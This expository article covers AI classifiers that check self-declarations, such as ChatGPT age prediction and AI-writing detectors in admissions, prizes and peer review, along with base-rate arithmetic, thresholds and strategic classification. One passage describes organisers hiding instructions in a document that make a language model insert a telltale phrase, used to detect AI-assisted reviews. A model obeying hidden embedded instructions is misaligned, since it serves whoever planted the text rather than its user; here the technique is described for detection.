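# Using AI classifiers to check what people declare about themselves

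## What it means to check a declaration with a classifier

A declaration, or attestation, is a statement that people make about themselves or their conduct and that others can hold them to, such as a ticked box, a signed form or a date of birth typed into a sign-up page. Universities, websites, literary prizes and welfare offices collect huge numbers of declarations, and they used to take most of them more or less on trust. Many now run the statement, or the work that comes with it, through a classifier, a model that turns data about a person or their work into a score and then uses a cut-off to assign a category such as "probably under 18" or "probably written by AI".

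The age check on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, shows the steps of checking a declaration with a classifier. Suppose a 34-year-old opens an account and enters her true date of birth. A model then estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day when she is active, her usage over time and her stated age, so her declaration is one of the inputs to the check on it. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics she talks about. The estimate can change, so the model may classify her as under 18 even after her account has been in the adult version for months.

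If it does, the system moves her to ChatGPT for Teens, which cuts back on graphic violence, sexual role play and some other material. She gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can ignore both and keep using the teen version. To get the adult version back, she goes to Persona, an outside verification company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on her account.

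Before the system can act on an age estimate, it needs a threshold, the score above which it raises a flag. OpenAI says that when it is unsure of someone's age, or has too little information, it defaults to the safer version. Some adults will therefore have to take a selfie to confirm their age so that fewer children get the adult version.

### The terms

A flag is a classifier output indicating that a declaration is probably false. The 34-year-old woman is a false positive because the model flagged her even though she told the truth. A 15-year-old boy who gives a false birth year and stays in the adult version is a false negative.

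| | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaration is true** | correct pass | false positive |
| **Declaration is false** | false negative | correct flag |

In some reports on age checks, a "positive" is a person the system accepts as old enough, and a false positive is a child it accepted. In the table, a false positive is always a true declaration that the model judged false, so anyone comparing age checks with text detectors has to convert those reports' figures first.

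The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true declarations that the classifier flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of false declarations that it flags. The base rate is the share of all checked declarations that are false. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. The PPV matters most to an accused person, and it can be low even for a good classifier when few declarations are false.

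Someone has to set the threshold for flagging a text, whether a vendor, an institution or a single user. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, estimates the probability that a text is AI-written, human or a mixture, then picks the most likely category and reports a confidence level. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran it on applications to an American master's programme and counted an essay only when the result was "AI written" with "high" confidence. A looser rule would have flagged more essays from the same scores. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, complain that the choice of threshold usually has no stated connection to the policy it serves.

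Makers of text detectors tend to calibrate them to flag very little human writing, as Isley and colleagues explain, which may let a lot of AI writing through. OpenAI leans the other way when it estimates age, accepting that it will flag more adults by mistake in order to miss fewer minors. Both choices can be sensible, because a wrongly flagged adult has to take a selfie, while a wrongly flagged student may have to repeat a course.

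### Why the signature stopped being enough

It is easy to lie on a form. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied made every applicant sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. The programme ran no detector, so it relied on the signature alone. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero judged to be mainly AI-written. That figure is subject to GPTZero's errors, but if it is even roughly right, signing the statement did not deter many applicants from using AI.

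Checking by hand works up to a point, but it is very slow. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize drew more than 7,800 entrants in 2026. When readers accused winners of using AI, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, talked to the five regional winners about how they worked and reviewed their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, reports that this took a month and satisfied the Foundation that the winners had not used AI. At that pace, checking every entrant would take about 130 years.

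Leaving declarations unchecked also harms honest people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that where nobody can verify a disclosure, reviewers must treat every submission as possibly AI-made, which makes review more work even when no AI was involved. The detector failures it cites date from 2023, and some detectors have improved since, but its argument still applies wherever verification is weak.

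Institutions want classifiers to provide a cheap first check of every declaration, so that people can spend their time on the few that seem wrong. They also hope that knowing about the check will deter people from lying. Whether classifiers achieve either aim is an empirical question.

An institution that chooses not to use a classifier may still have to deal with the results when someone else does. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation said it did not use AI checkers because feeding them unpublished fiction raised concerns about consent and ownership. According to its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), it relied instead on trust and on personal statements from all the shortlisted writers that they had not used AI. By then an outside reader had run one winning story through Pangram, a commercial detector, which scored it as 100% AI, as Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction*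 recounts. That check led to the month of interviews, even though the Foundation had declined to run one itself.

Classifiers don't make declarations obsolete, because a signed statement establishes what a person is answerable for and a classifier score cannot. The Caine Prize for African Writing went through a similar episode that autumn. It cleared its winner, then introduced AI declarations for publishers and every shortlisted writer (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

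### Four families of declaration

Declarations about AI use are the newest family. A student states that an essay is her own work, or a scientist promises to follow a rule about AI when reviewing papers. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, asked its 2026 reviewers which of two policies they wanted to follow, one that banned language models or one that allowed them for background help and polishing. It could reject papers submitted by reviewers who broke the policy it assigned them. Detectors in this family analyze patterns of style in the text.

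To check a declared age, the model estimates the person's age from their face or from how they use an account. This is called age estimation, as distinct from age verification, which takes the age from a document or record.

When people declare who they are, the software typically scores how closely a live picture of their face resembles the photograph on an ID.

The last category covers benefit claims and compliance forms, in which claimants report their income or who is in their household, or businesses state that they have followed a rule. The model looks for combinations of answers and history that resemble earlier declarations investigators found false or mistaken.

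The model nearly always measures a proxy, a trait that stands in for the declared fact. For example, smooth, even prose is used as a proxy for breaking a rule about AI, and late-night chatbot use as a proxy for being an adult.

### Inferring, matching and observing

A classifier infers whether a declaration is true from how closely the case resembles patterns learned from similar cases. It has no direct evidence, such as observation of the student writing or the user's birth certificate.

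Matching a declaration against a record works differently. A welfare office that compares the income on a claim with the income in a tax record has two statements about one fact, which either agree or don't. A document check does the same with a passport. Matching goes wrong when the record is out of date, belongs to a namesake or covers a different period, but the person can then dispute a particular entry. A detector result such as "The detector returned 0.87", an example from Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, gives an author no claim to rebut.

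Observation gives still more direct evidence of what the person did. An organiser can plant a marker in a document by hiding an instruction, invisible to a human reader, that makes a language model insert a particular phrase into whatever it writes. If the phrase turns up in a review, the document very probably went through a model, but its absence shows little because the reviewer may have noticed the hidden instruction. Organisers can also use logs of the writing process. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends keystroke records or video of the writing session as evidence alongside a text detector. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the Caine Prize's investigators examined drafts and timestamps and concluded that the author had spent 27 hours on a story that Pangram had flagged almost in full. Diaz-Rodriguez and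 Jia argue that a complete enough trace lets a checker verify a declaration directly instead of reconstructing what happened statistically.

People also just ask. One student who had left AI use off a declaration form told examiners about it in an oral exam, in a case from OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). (The OIA is the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales.)

These kinds of checks overlap. Matching a face to a passport photo yields a similarity score with a threshold, so it can fail the way a classifier fails. And if Persona asks the 34-year-old woman only for a selfie when she appeals, it has no birth date to read, so a second classifier has to estimate her age from her face.

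### What a flag sets off

Two universities can use the same detector with the same threshold and still run very different checks, because their adjudicators treat flags differently. The adjudicator is the person or body that decides what happens after a flag. One university may have a member of staff look more closely at each flagged case, while the other treats the flag itself as almost conclusive.

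Official policy almost always describes a classifier's flag as a reason to look more closely. Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, warns that its AI report should not be the sole basis for action against a student. The University of Melbourne tells staff to consider further evidence before they report anyone, but students and tutors there told Farrago, the student newspaper, that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes emails and documents indicating that Australian Catholic University regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. The university's deputy vice-chancellor disagreed and said that it had immediately dismissed any case with no other evidence.

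A fairly reliable way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the flagged person does nothing. Under OIA's *Casework note*, the burden of proof lies with the institution, so the student should be safe unless the institution can prove its case. At Adelphi University in New York, a professor who had reported a student over a 100% Turnitin score wrote to him that the system seemed to hold him responsible by default unless he contested the claim again. The email is in the record of Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. By this test, ChatGPT's age check also decides the case, since the account stays in the teen version until its owner acts. The penalty is light, though, and most adults can undo it with a selfie.

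How good the classifier has to be depends on what happens after it flags a text. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would accept a weakly calibrated screen if it only decides which texts a human reads first. Where a flag can lead to a rejected paper or a misconduct case, they want the institution to state in advance what rate of false accusation it will tolerate. Even when a flag only prompts a human to look into a text, the inquiry itself can do harm. One nursing student in Bergin's report waited six months for her university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate position.

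### Where the evidence comes from

Part of the argument can be made without data. The share of flags that are correct can be calculated from the false positive rate, the true positive rate and the base rate, and is only as accurate as those three numbers. Similarly, models of strategic behaviour can be used to derive who would lie, who would admit the truth and who would turn to evasion (acting to keep the classifier from flagging a false declaration). These results assume that people weigh what they could gain and lose as the model specifies, which real applicants may not do.

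Researchers measure a detector's error rates in controlled tests by running it on items whose origin they know and counting its mistakes. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) did this with peer reviews and found that detectors gave the label "AI-generated" to a non-trivial fraction of reviews that humans had written and AI had only polished. Such error rates are reliable for the items tested but less reliable for other writers and newer models, and a fixed test collection quickly becomes outdated.

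Field studies involve real people and real stakes, but the researcher seldom knows who told the truth. Isley and colleagues checked for false positives by running GPTZero on essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used such a tool. Any flag on those essays would very likely have been a false positive, and there were virtually none. No similar method exists for false negatives, and Isley and colleagues think their estimate of AI use is probably too low.

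Experiments on people can show cause and effect. If researchers warn a randomly chosen group of participants about a detector, and that group lies less than the others, the warning caused the difference. But the stakes are usually small, and how people behave over a few dollars in an online study may be a poor guide to how they behave with a degree or a rent payment at risk.

Official inquiries and courts can obtain internal documents that researchers never see, so they are the best source on how an institution handles a flag. They are unreliable on how often the process goes wrong, because they hear about the cases that someone fought or that became scandals. OIA notes that students who get off lightly may be less likely to complain, and that its complaints data cannot show how much AI use goes undetected. Court rulings are also narrower than readers tend to assume. When Marber annulled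 Adelphi's finding, the law allowed her to ask only whether the university had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules, so she did not have to decide who wrote the essay.

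## What a flag proves: proxies, base rates and thresholds

A detector can correctly flag a peer review as written with a language model's help even when the reviewer has kept every rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe two reviewers, here called Anna and Ben. Anna reads the manuscript, writes a full assessment and asks a chatbot to correct her English, which most conferences allow. Ben pastes the confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, which is a breach whatever he does next, and then writes every word of his review himself. A text detector will probably give Anna's review the higher score.

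### The proxy gap

The detector estimates whether a model wrote the text, but the conference needs to know whether the reviewer worked within its rules. This difference is the proxy gap, and a more accurate detector would not close it. Even a perfect detector would pick up every phrase the chatbot changed for Anna and find nothing in Ben's review.

Whether undisclosed AI use breaks a rule also depends on where the paper is submitted. In 2026, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, let authors use AI for routine language editing without disclosing it, while ICLR, another such conference, required them to declare any use of a language model. An author who polished a paper with a chatbot and didn't disclose it would have broken ICLR's rule but not NeurIPS's, even though a detector would give the paper the same score in both cases.

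The rules don't clearly cover some cases, such as a reviewer who jots down her objections as bullet points and has a model expand them into a full review. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would put this in its own category unless the conference assigns it to an existing one. They point out that reviews a model corrected, expanded from notes or wrote outright can all read alike, so a classifier given only the finished text can't reliably tell them apart.

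A text detector does suit a rule that bans all AI-generated content. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia accept that spam filtering and some publishing use such bans, but they expect the bans to cover a shrinking share of decisions. Images raise the same difficulty as text. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that detection can estimate whether an image is synthetic but usually can't establish who made it or whether they had permission.

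Age checks have a proxy gap too. Users declare a date of birth, but a face model measures how old someone looks, and a behavioural model measures how closely an account's activity resembles that of known teenagers. A face model may rate a baby-faced 20-year-old as younger than a bearded 16-year-old. When people share an account, a flag can be right about the person using it even though the declaration is true, for example if a mother signs up with her own birth date and hands the phone to her 12-year-old.

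A welfare office faces the same problem, since its model judges claims by how closely they resemble past errors. A cleaner with three employers and wages that change every week may report every hour correctly and still file a claim that looks like a typical overpayment. A claim from someone with one steady job may look entirely ordinary even though it leaves out a partner who moved in last month. Even when the office finds a wrong figure, it can't tell from the form whether the claimant lied or made an honest mistake.

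### From a flag to a probability

Even if there were no proxy gap and the classifier measured exactly the fact that the person declared, the adjudicator would still need to know the PPV, the probability that a flagged declaration is false.

Write b for the base rate. Of all the declarations checked, a share b × TPR are false and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × FPR are true and flagged. The PPV is the correctly flagged share divided by everything flagged:

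PPV = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easier to use with odds. The odds that a declaration is false after a flag equal the odds before the flag multiplied by TPR/FPR, the ratio of the detector's true positive rate to its false positive rate. A detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01 therefore multiplies the odds by 80. Whether that makes a false declaration likely depends on the odds before the flag.

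Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia apply such a detector, which they consider strong by current standards, to a conference with 20,000 submissions.

| Base rate | FPR | Rule-breakers flagged | Honest authors flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 800 of 1,000 | 190 of 19,000 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 160 of 200 | 198 of 19,800 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 160 of 200 | 990 of 19,800 | 14% |

When one author in 20 breaks the rule, four flags in five are correct. When one in 100 does, the same detector flags more honest authors than dishonest ones. With the looser threshold, about six in seven of the authors it flags are innocent. The last row slightly understates the PPV, because it holds the TPR at 0.80, while loosening the threshold on a real detector would also catch more rule-breakers. But even if the detector caught all 200, the PPV would rise only to 17%.

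The same arithmetic makes flags more reliable when rule-breaking is common. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, 16% of the flags are correct. If half are, 95% of the flags are correct. In the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, an estimated 56% of applicants submitted AI-written essays. If rule-breaking were that common at the conference, 99% of the flags in the conference example would be correct. The concern would then be the rule-breakers who weren't flagged, who would make up about one in five of the authors who passed.

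So one person may accurately call a detector usually wrong while another accurately calls the same product nearly always right, because they use it in places with different base rates. An adjudicator has to estimate the base rate herself, and an honest estimate is often a wide range.

The proxy gap can also raise the FPR, because vendors usually measure that rate on text that humans wrote unaided, while many honest authors use help that the rules allow. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector flags 1% of unaided papers and 10% of papers that a human wrote and a model polished, and that 30% of rule-abiding authors had their papers polished. Its FPR among all rule-abiding authors is then 3.7%. At a 5% base rate, it would flag 703 honest authors instead of 190, and the PPV would fall from 81% to 53%, even though the detector still met its advertised error rate on unaided text.

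According to Schnell, a score such as "98% AI-generated" might be the probability that AI wrote the text, but it might also be the share of sentences that look AI-written, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw model score rescaled to look like a probability. Even a true probability depends on an assumed base rate. Suppose the vendor tuned the score on a collection that was half human and half AI. In that collection, 98% means odds of 49 to 1. In a class where 5% of essays are AI-written, the same evidence gives a probability of about 72%, and in a class where 1% are, about 33%. Schnell shows that the probability could reach 100% only if no human could have written the text, which is implausible for a student essay.

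### The older version of the problem

The clinical psychologists Meehl and Rosen argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed colleagues confusing how often patients with a condition show a certain sign with how often people who show the sign have the condition.

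Their standard is harsh on the conference detector. At a 1% base rate, a conference that ran no detector and believed everybody would be wrong about 200 authors. With the detector it would be wrong about 238, because it would miss 40 rule-breakers and accuse 198 honest people. At a 5% base rate the detector earns its place, cutting the number of mistakes from 1,000 to 390. (This count treats a missed cheat and a false accusation as equally bad, which few people believe.)

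The best-known table on the subject comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which a scientific committee of the US National Research Council reviewed polygraph screening of staff at nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. The polygraph is closely comparable to AI detectors because it also uses a proxy to check what people say about themselves. It records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance. The Council notes that practitioners claim only that these responses tend to be stronger when people lie, not that the polygraph measures lying directly.

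The reactions that examiners associate with lying can also be stronger when people are afraid of being disbelieved. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react much as examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty.

For its table the committee imagined a test more accurate than it believed the polygraph to be, with an accuracy index of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. (Research on text detectors uses the same index under the name AUROC.) It then applied the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. These are the National Research Council's figures for the people who fail:

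| Share of liars the test catches | Suspects who fail: guilty / innocent | Employees who fail: spies / loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 / 800 | 8 / 1,598 |
| 50% | 2,500 / 170 | 5 / 340 |
| 20% | 1,000 / 19 | 2 / 39 |

Among the suspects, at least 83% of those who fail the test are guilty, whatever the setting. Among the employees, the setting that catches eight of the ten spies also fails 1,598 loyal people. A stricter setting clears nearly all the loyal employees but misses eight of the spies. The test then classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that would be correct if everyone were declared loyal without testing.

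How much a flag proves can depend far more on how common lying is than on the classifier's accuracy. According to *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to a National Research Council report, raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the number of false positives per correct flag to about a third, with the threshold set to catch half the liars. Going from one liar in two people to one in 1,000 multiplies that number by about 1,000. When a kind of false declaration is rare, a good reason for checking a particular person may therefore make a flag more reliable than several generations of better classifiers would.

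A commission on FBI security proposed testing only staff in the most sensitive posts, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council objected that testing fewer people would reduce the number of false positives but not the chance that any particular failed test was wrong. To reduce that chance, the employer has to choose people who are more likely to be lying, using evidence that doesn't depend on the test.

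Officials can also read too much into a pass. The National Research Council encountered a widespread belief among counterintelligence officials that someone who had passed the polygraph was "cleared". In the strict row of the table, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%.

### Many checks on one person

An FPR describes a single check, and people rarely face only one. Suppose an honest student hands in 40 pieces of work over a degree and the university runs each through a detector with an FPR of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that she is falsely flagged at least once is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Among 1,000 such students, about 331 would be falsely flagged at least once. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would reduce that number to about 39.

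The 33% figure assumes that false flags are independent of one another, and they may not be. If a detector flags a student's work because of their ordinary prose style, it will flag their later work too. In the extreme case, the same ten students in 1,000 would receive all 400 false flags, one on every piece of work. The real share of honest students who are ever flagged is therefore likely to be lower than 33%, with some of them flagged many times.

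Repeated flags on one student can mislead because the same writing style may trigger all of them. An adjudicator who sees five flags may multiply five 1% false positive rates together and conclude that the odds against an innocent explanation are ten billion to one. If the student's style is the cause, the chance of an innocent student getting all five flags could be closer to one in 100.

Running the text through several detectors doesn't solve this problem. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers had written for a language test. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same three essays at most, but they all flagged 18. Those 18 were unusually predictable to a language model, and several early detectors relied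 on predictability. Detectors have changed a lot since 2023, so the error rate is out of date, but any two detectors that rely on similar features will still tend to make the same mistakes.

Errors can also accumulate within a single check. A welfare or security system may watch hundreds of indicators and flag anyone who matches enough of them. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and a rule that flags anyone with 15 or more matches. An innocent person matches five on average, and about 226 innocent people in every million reach 15. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is only about 3 in 10^35, which can make a flag look damning, but the rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000. Here dependence between indicators leads to more false flags, because one unusual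 event, such as a divorce or a move abroad, can trigger a dozen matches together.

The more data an institution holds about people, the more chances they also have to match. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators. Each indicator matches an innocent resident 0.5% of the time in a lightly watched neighbourhood and 2% of the time in a more heavily watched one. The system therefore flags 1.4% of innocent residents in the first neighbourhood and 32.3% in the second. Four times the exposure produces about 23 times the rate of false alerts, even though the same rule applies to everyone. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts in both neighbourhoods but widen the ratio between them.

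### Where to put the threshold

No threshold removes both kinds of error as long as some honest and some dishonest cases look alike. Schnell states the limit for text. Human writers and AI models each have some probability of producing any given essay. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when no essay could come from both. If human and AI essays are equally common, the lowest average error rate any detector could reach is ½ × (1 − TV). At a TV of 0.9, even an ideal detector gets 5% of essays wrong. A longer text or a record of the drafts can increase the distance by giving the detector more evidence, but moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

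How to make that exchange depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a declaration is false, given everything the adjudicator knows. Let C_fp be the cost of acting against an honest person and C_fn the cost of letting a false declaration pass. If she acts, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If she does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to:

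p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If wrongly failing a student is nine times as bad as letting a cheating student pass, the university should fail a student only when p is above 0.9. No row in the conference table reaches 0.9, not even the one where four flags in five are correct. If letting a minor into an adult service is nine times as bad as making an adult take a selfie, the service should ask for a selfie whenever p is above 0.1.

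The rule also determines how strong the classifier's evidence has to be. By Bayes' rule, the institution should act when the evidence is more than (C_fp / C_fn) × (1 − b) / b times as likely to come from a false declaration as from a true one. With costs of nine to one, that is 9 times when half of all declarations are false, 171 times when 5% are and 891 times when 1% are. A vendor who ships one threshold to every customer therefore can't get it right for all of them. The National Research Council likewise recommends a "suspicious" cut-off where liars are common and a "friendly" one where they are rare.

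A written threshold does not guarantee consistent treatment when people interpret the output. The National Research Council reports a 1981 study in which six experienced interpreters read the polygraph charts of 30 people, half of them innocent. With the cutoff for guilt set at the same point on an eight-step confidence scale, the most cautious interpreter would have judged 27% of the innocent people guilty, and the most suspicious 76%.

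The harms on each side are harder to estimate. The National Research Council declined to put numbers on them for the polygraph, because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. A university's reputation suffers when cheats get through, but most of the harm of a false accusation falls on the student, so an institution that counts only its own losses will act on flags too readily.

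Asking the public may not settle it either. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens passengers for possible terrorists and serious criminals. They estimated that respondents would think false positive rates of up to 9.7% for sea travel and 14.7% for air travel justified for the sake of safety. The rate for air travel is about one innocent passenger in seven. Finns' unusually strong trust in their authorities may explain part of this, but the researchers also wonder whether people can properly weigh harm to somebody else.

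Setting the tolerated FPR in advance, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend, guards against moving the threshold to catch a particular person. But it doesn't determine the PPV. If a conference holds its FPR to 1%, most of the people it accuses may still be innocent.

### Counting rule-breakers without identifying them

A detector that is too weak to accuse anyone can still give a good estimate of how many people broke a rule. Let F be the share of all declarations that the detector flags. Some of those flags are correct and some are false, so F = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR. If the error rates are known, the base rate follows:

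b = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the middle row of the conference table, the detector flags 358 of 20,000 submissions, or 1.79%. Subtracting the 1% FPR and dividing by 0.79 gives the correct rate of rule-breaking, 1%. Yet more than half of those 358 people are innocent, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. Knowing how often false flags and missed cases occur makes it possible to roughly correct for them across thousands of people, but not to determine whether a single author broke the rule.

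The estimate depends on the error rates used to calculate it, and errors in those rates matter most when the base rate is low. If the detector's actual FPR were 0.5%, the same 358 flags would imply that 1.6% of authors broke the rule. If it were 1.5%, they would imply only 0.4%. When the behaviour is common, small errors in the FPR hardly matter, and the main uncertainty is how much the detector misses. A finding that roughly half of a group used AI can therefore be fairly reliable, even though it doesn't justify punishing any particular member.

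A count of AI-written text is also only a proxy for a count of false declarations, unless the rule bans AI-written text. Researchers have estimated that models modified a substantial share of the review text at AI conferences, but Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that a conference chair can't use such an estimate to identify which reviews broke a rule. Under most current policies, some of those reviews didn't break any.

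### Flags that only start an inquiry

Institutions reasonably answer much of this arithmetic by saying that a flag only prompts someone to look, so it doesn't matter if most flags are wrong. The cost rule supports them up to a point. If an inquiry is a short email asking for drafts, and it does an honest author a twentieth of the harm that a missed violation does the conference, it is worth sending whenever p is above about 5%. Even the worst row of the conference table has a PPV of 14%, well above that threshold.

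Medicine has worked this way for decades. A mammogram is cheap and moderately accurate, and most women with a positive result do not have cancer, but a biopsy can then give a much more reliable answer. The National Research Council found that this comparison fails for the polygraph because no better test exists to follow it. It reported that follow-up investigations at the US Department of Energy almost always cleared people who had failed the polygraph, unless they had confessed during the examination. Nearly all of them may have been loyal, as the table would predict, or the investigators may have had no way to recognise a spy.

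The reply therefore depends on what the inquiry can find out. In the worst row, 160 of the 1,150 flags are correct. Staff might follow up by examining drafts and notes. If that catches 90% of the rule-breakers and wrongly condemns 2% of the honest authors, with errors unrelated to the detector's, staff end up with 144 correct findings and about 20 false ones, so 88% are right. If they instead run the text through another detector, or read it and decide that it sounds like a chatbot, they may condemn a large share of the honest authors again, because those authors were flagged for prose that resembles AI prose and the new check relies on the same resemblance.

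An inquiry also has to do little harm to the person under it, and many do more. The National Research Council, drawing on the report of the commission on FBI security, recounts that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, with the officers in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The commission recommended that the FBI never penalise anyone solely because of a polygraph result, which was already the rule at the Department of Energy. But such a rule governs only the final decision, and an open case can harm someone long before then. The nursing student who waited six months for her university to clear her was also only under inquiry. If an inquiry can lead to someone losing a job, C_fp is much higher than when it involves only an email, so the institution needs a much higher p before opening one.

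A large number of inquiries makes delay more likely. In the worst row, staff must open about seven inquiries for every rule-breaker they could find. Peer review also has a deadline. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that the organisers must resolve a flagged review within the review cycle or leave the paper short of reviews.

The same arithmetic applies to air passenger screening in the EU, although it doesn't check declarations. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would produce about 500,000 false positives a year there. EU law requires a person to review every automated match before officials pass it to the police or other authorities, but Wernick and colleagues think the courts expect too much of this review. Reviewers can still let false positives through, and passengers have little chance to correct these mistakes because the law keeps them from learning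 how the software reached its result.

The reply is strongest when the institution requires better evidence for more serious consequences. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose steps that go from no action to a request for clarification, a request for structured disclosure, human review and finally a sanction, which they would never base on the detector's report alone. They also want the report to state a probability and its limits, for instance that the estimated probability of prohibited drafting is 0.38 but is unreliable for reviews under 300 words. On that evidence, a conference could reasonably ask Anna to send the draft she wrote before the chatbot corrected it, but could not reasonably reject her paper.

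## How dishonest and honest people respond to being checked

Vendors usually measure a detector's error rates on writing by people who had no reason to respond to it. Once a university announces that it will run every essay through a detector, some students who use AI will disguise it and others will stop. Some students who never used AI will rewrite sentences that sound too smooth, or save every draft in case somebody asks. These responses change how strongly a flag indicates that a student used AI.

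### The game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave an influential model of the problem in *Strategic Classification* (2015). They start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who heard about the rule could buy books nobody reads.

In the model, the institution first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost. The institution then applies the rule to the resulting features. Its payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their original features. A person's payoff is 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so people facing rejection will change their features only if that costs less than 2.

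Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 students declare that they wrote their own essays, and a detector scores each essay from 0 to 100 for how human it looks. The scores are evenly spread, and the honest students are the 40 who score above 60. The university flags every essay below a pass mark. Raising an essay's score takes 0.1 units of effort per point, so nobody will raise a score by 20 points or more.

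| Pass mark | False declarations that pass | Honest students who must pay to pass | Average cost per honest student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |

With a pass mark of 60, the university would judge every student correctly if none of them changed their essays in response. But the 20 dishonest students whose essays initially score between 40 and 60 disguise them and pass. With a pass mark of 80, passing is worth the effort for every honest student but for no dishonest student, so the university judges everyone correctly.

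The main result of Hardt and colleagues generalises this shift of the pass mark to costs that add up like the price of books, where going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. For such costs, an institution can efficiently learn from labelled examples a rule whose accuracy is as close as it likes to the best achievable. For costs in general, even getting near the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

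They also tried the method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the researchers had misjudged the spammers' costs. The researchers simulated the gaming, so the test doesn't show how actual spammers would have reacted.

Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the rule secret a robust alternative. Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out by watching who passes.

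### What honest people pay

The last column of the table shows what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the social burden, the average cost of passing for people who deserve to pass. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can't become more accurate than it would be with the naive pass mark without increasing this burden. The most accurate rule is also the most burdensome one worth considering. In many cases they recommend a rule between the naive pass mark and the most accurate one, for instance when an aid agency is deciding who needs help after a disaster. People in real need are the least able to meet a demanding test, but the agency can't ignore gaming either.

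The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who learned English late makes more errors than an equally careful native speaker, so she has to do more to qualify, and the gap between them grows as the employer tolerates fewer errors. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under a simple model of how hard it is to raise a score, a stricter cut-off widened the difference in burden between the two groups.

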